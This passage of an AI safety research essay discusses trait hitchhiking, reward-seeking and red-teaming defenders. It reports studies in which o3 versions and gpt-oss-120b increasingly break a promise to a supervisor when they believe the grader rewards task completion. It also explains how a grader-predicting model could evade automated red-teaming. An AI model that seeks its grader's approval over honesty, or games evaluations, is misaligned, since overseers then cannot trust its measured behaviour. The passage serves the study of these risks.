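*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates the effect with a small artificial policy whose reward was determined by a hidden quality of each action. The researchers kept the reward fixed and varied the settings for a trait that did not affect it, including the trait's correlation with the hidden quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It could not spread if none of the available actions showed it.

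Distrust of unusual wording could spread among defenders in this way. If nearly every oddly worded request in training is an attack, distrust accompanies the safe replies that earn reward. Self-RedTeam includes harmless requests that look suspicious, which should weaken this link because a defender loses reward for distrusting them.

### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to pursue the approval of whatever scores it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "grader" for any automated process that scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that wants to do what they intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader.

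The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. If the copies behaved differently, their beliefs about these preferences had affected their choices. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

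Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
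| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later versions also followed the grader more on average across 14 coding evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. A separate experiment compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

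Automated red-teaming would have trouble exposing this fault. An attacker earns reward only when the judge records a violation, and a defender that has learned to predict the judge avoids the outputs it would flag. The attack success rate therefore falls, as it would after a real repair. This defender would behave differently from a repaired one only where the judge is wrong or absent, and the attacker earns no reward for searching there. Højmark and colleagues point out more generally that training cannot penalise a reward-seeking model that predicts its grader correctly, and that a wider range of training tasks may not solve the problem.

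More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they all come from one environment, a habit that works only there can earn reward as often as a general habit of working out what the grader wants. If the tasks are split evenly across 100 environments, a specialised habit helps with only ten tasks, while the general one can still help with all 1,000. The essay *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a toy mathematical model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over.

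*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research, which studies and tests for misaligned behaviour in AI models, wrote it with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

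Proposers and attackers both make training more varied, so the prediction could apply to either. But neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues set out to study generated attacks, so it is too early to list reward-seeking as a known side effect of training on such attacks.

Reinforcement learning does not always seem to have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. To test directly whether training on generated attacks has this effect, researchers could apply the same method to a defender before and after that training, and to a copy given the same amount of ordinary training instead.
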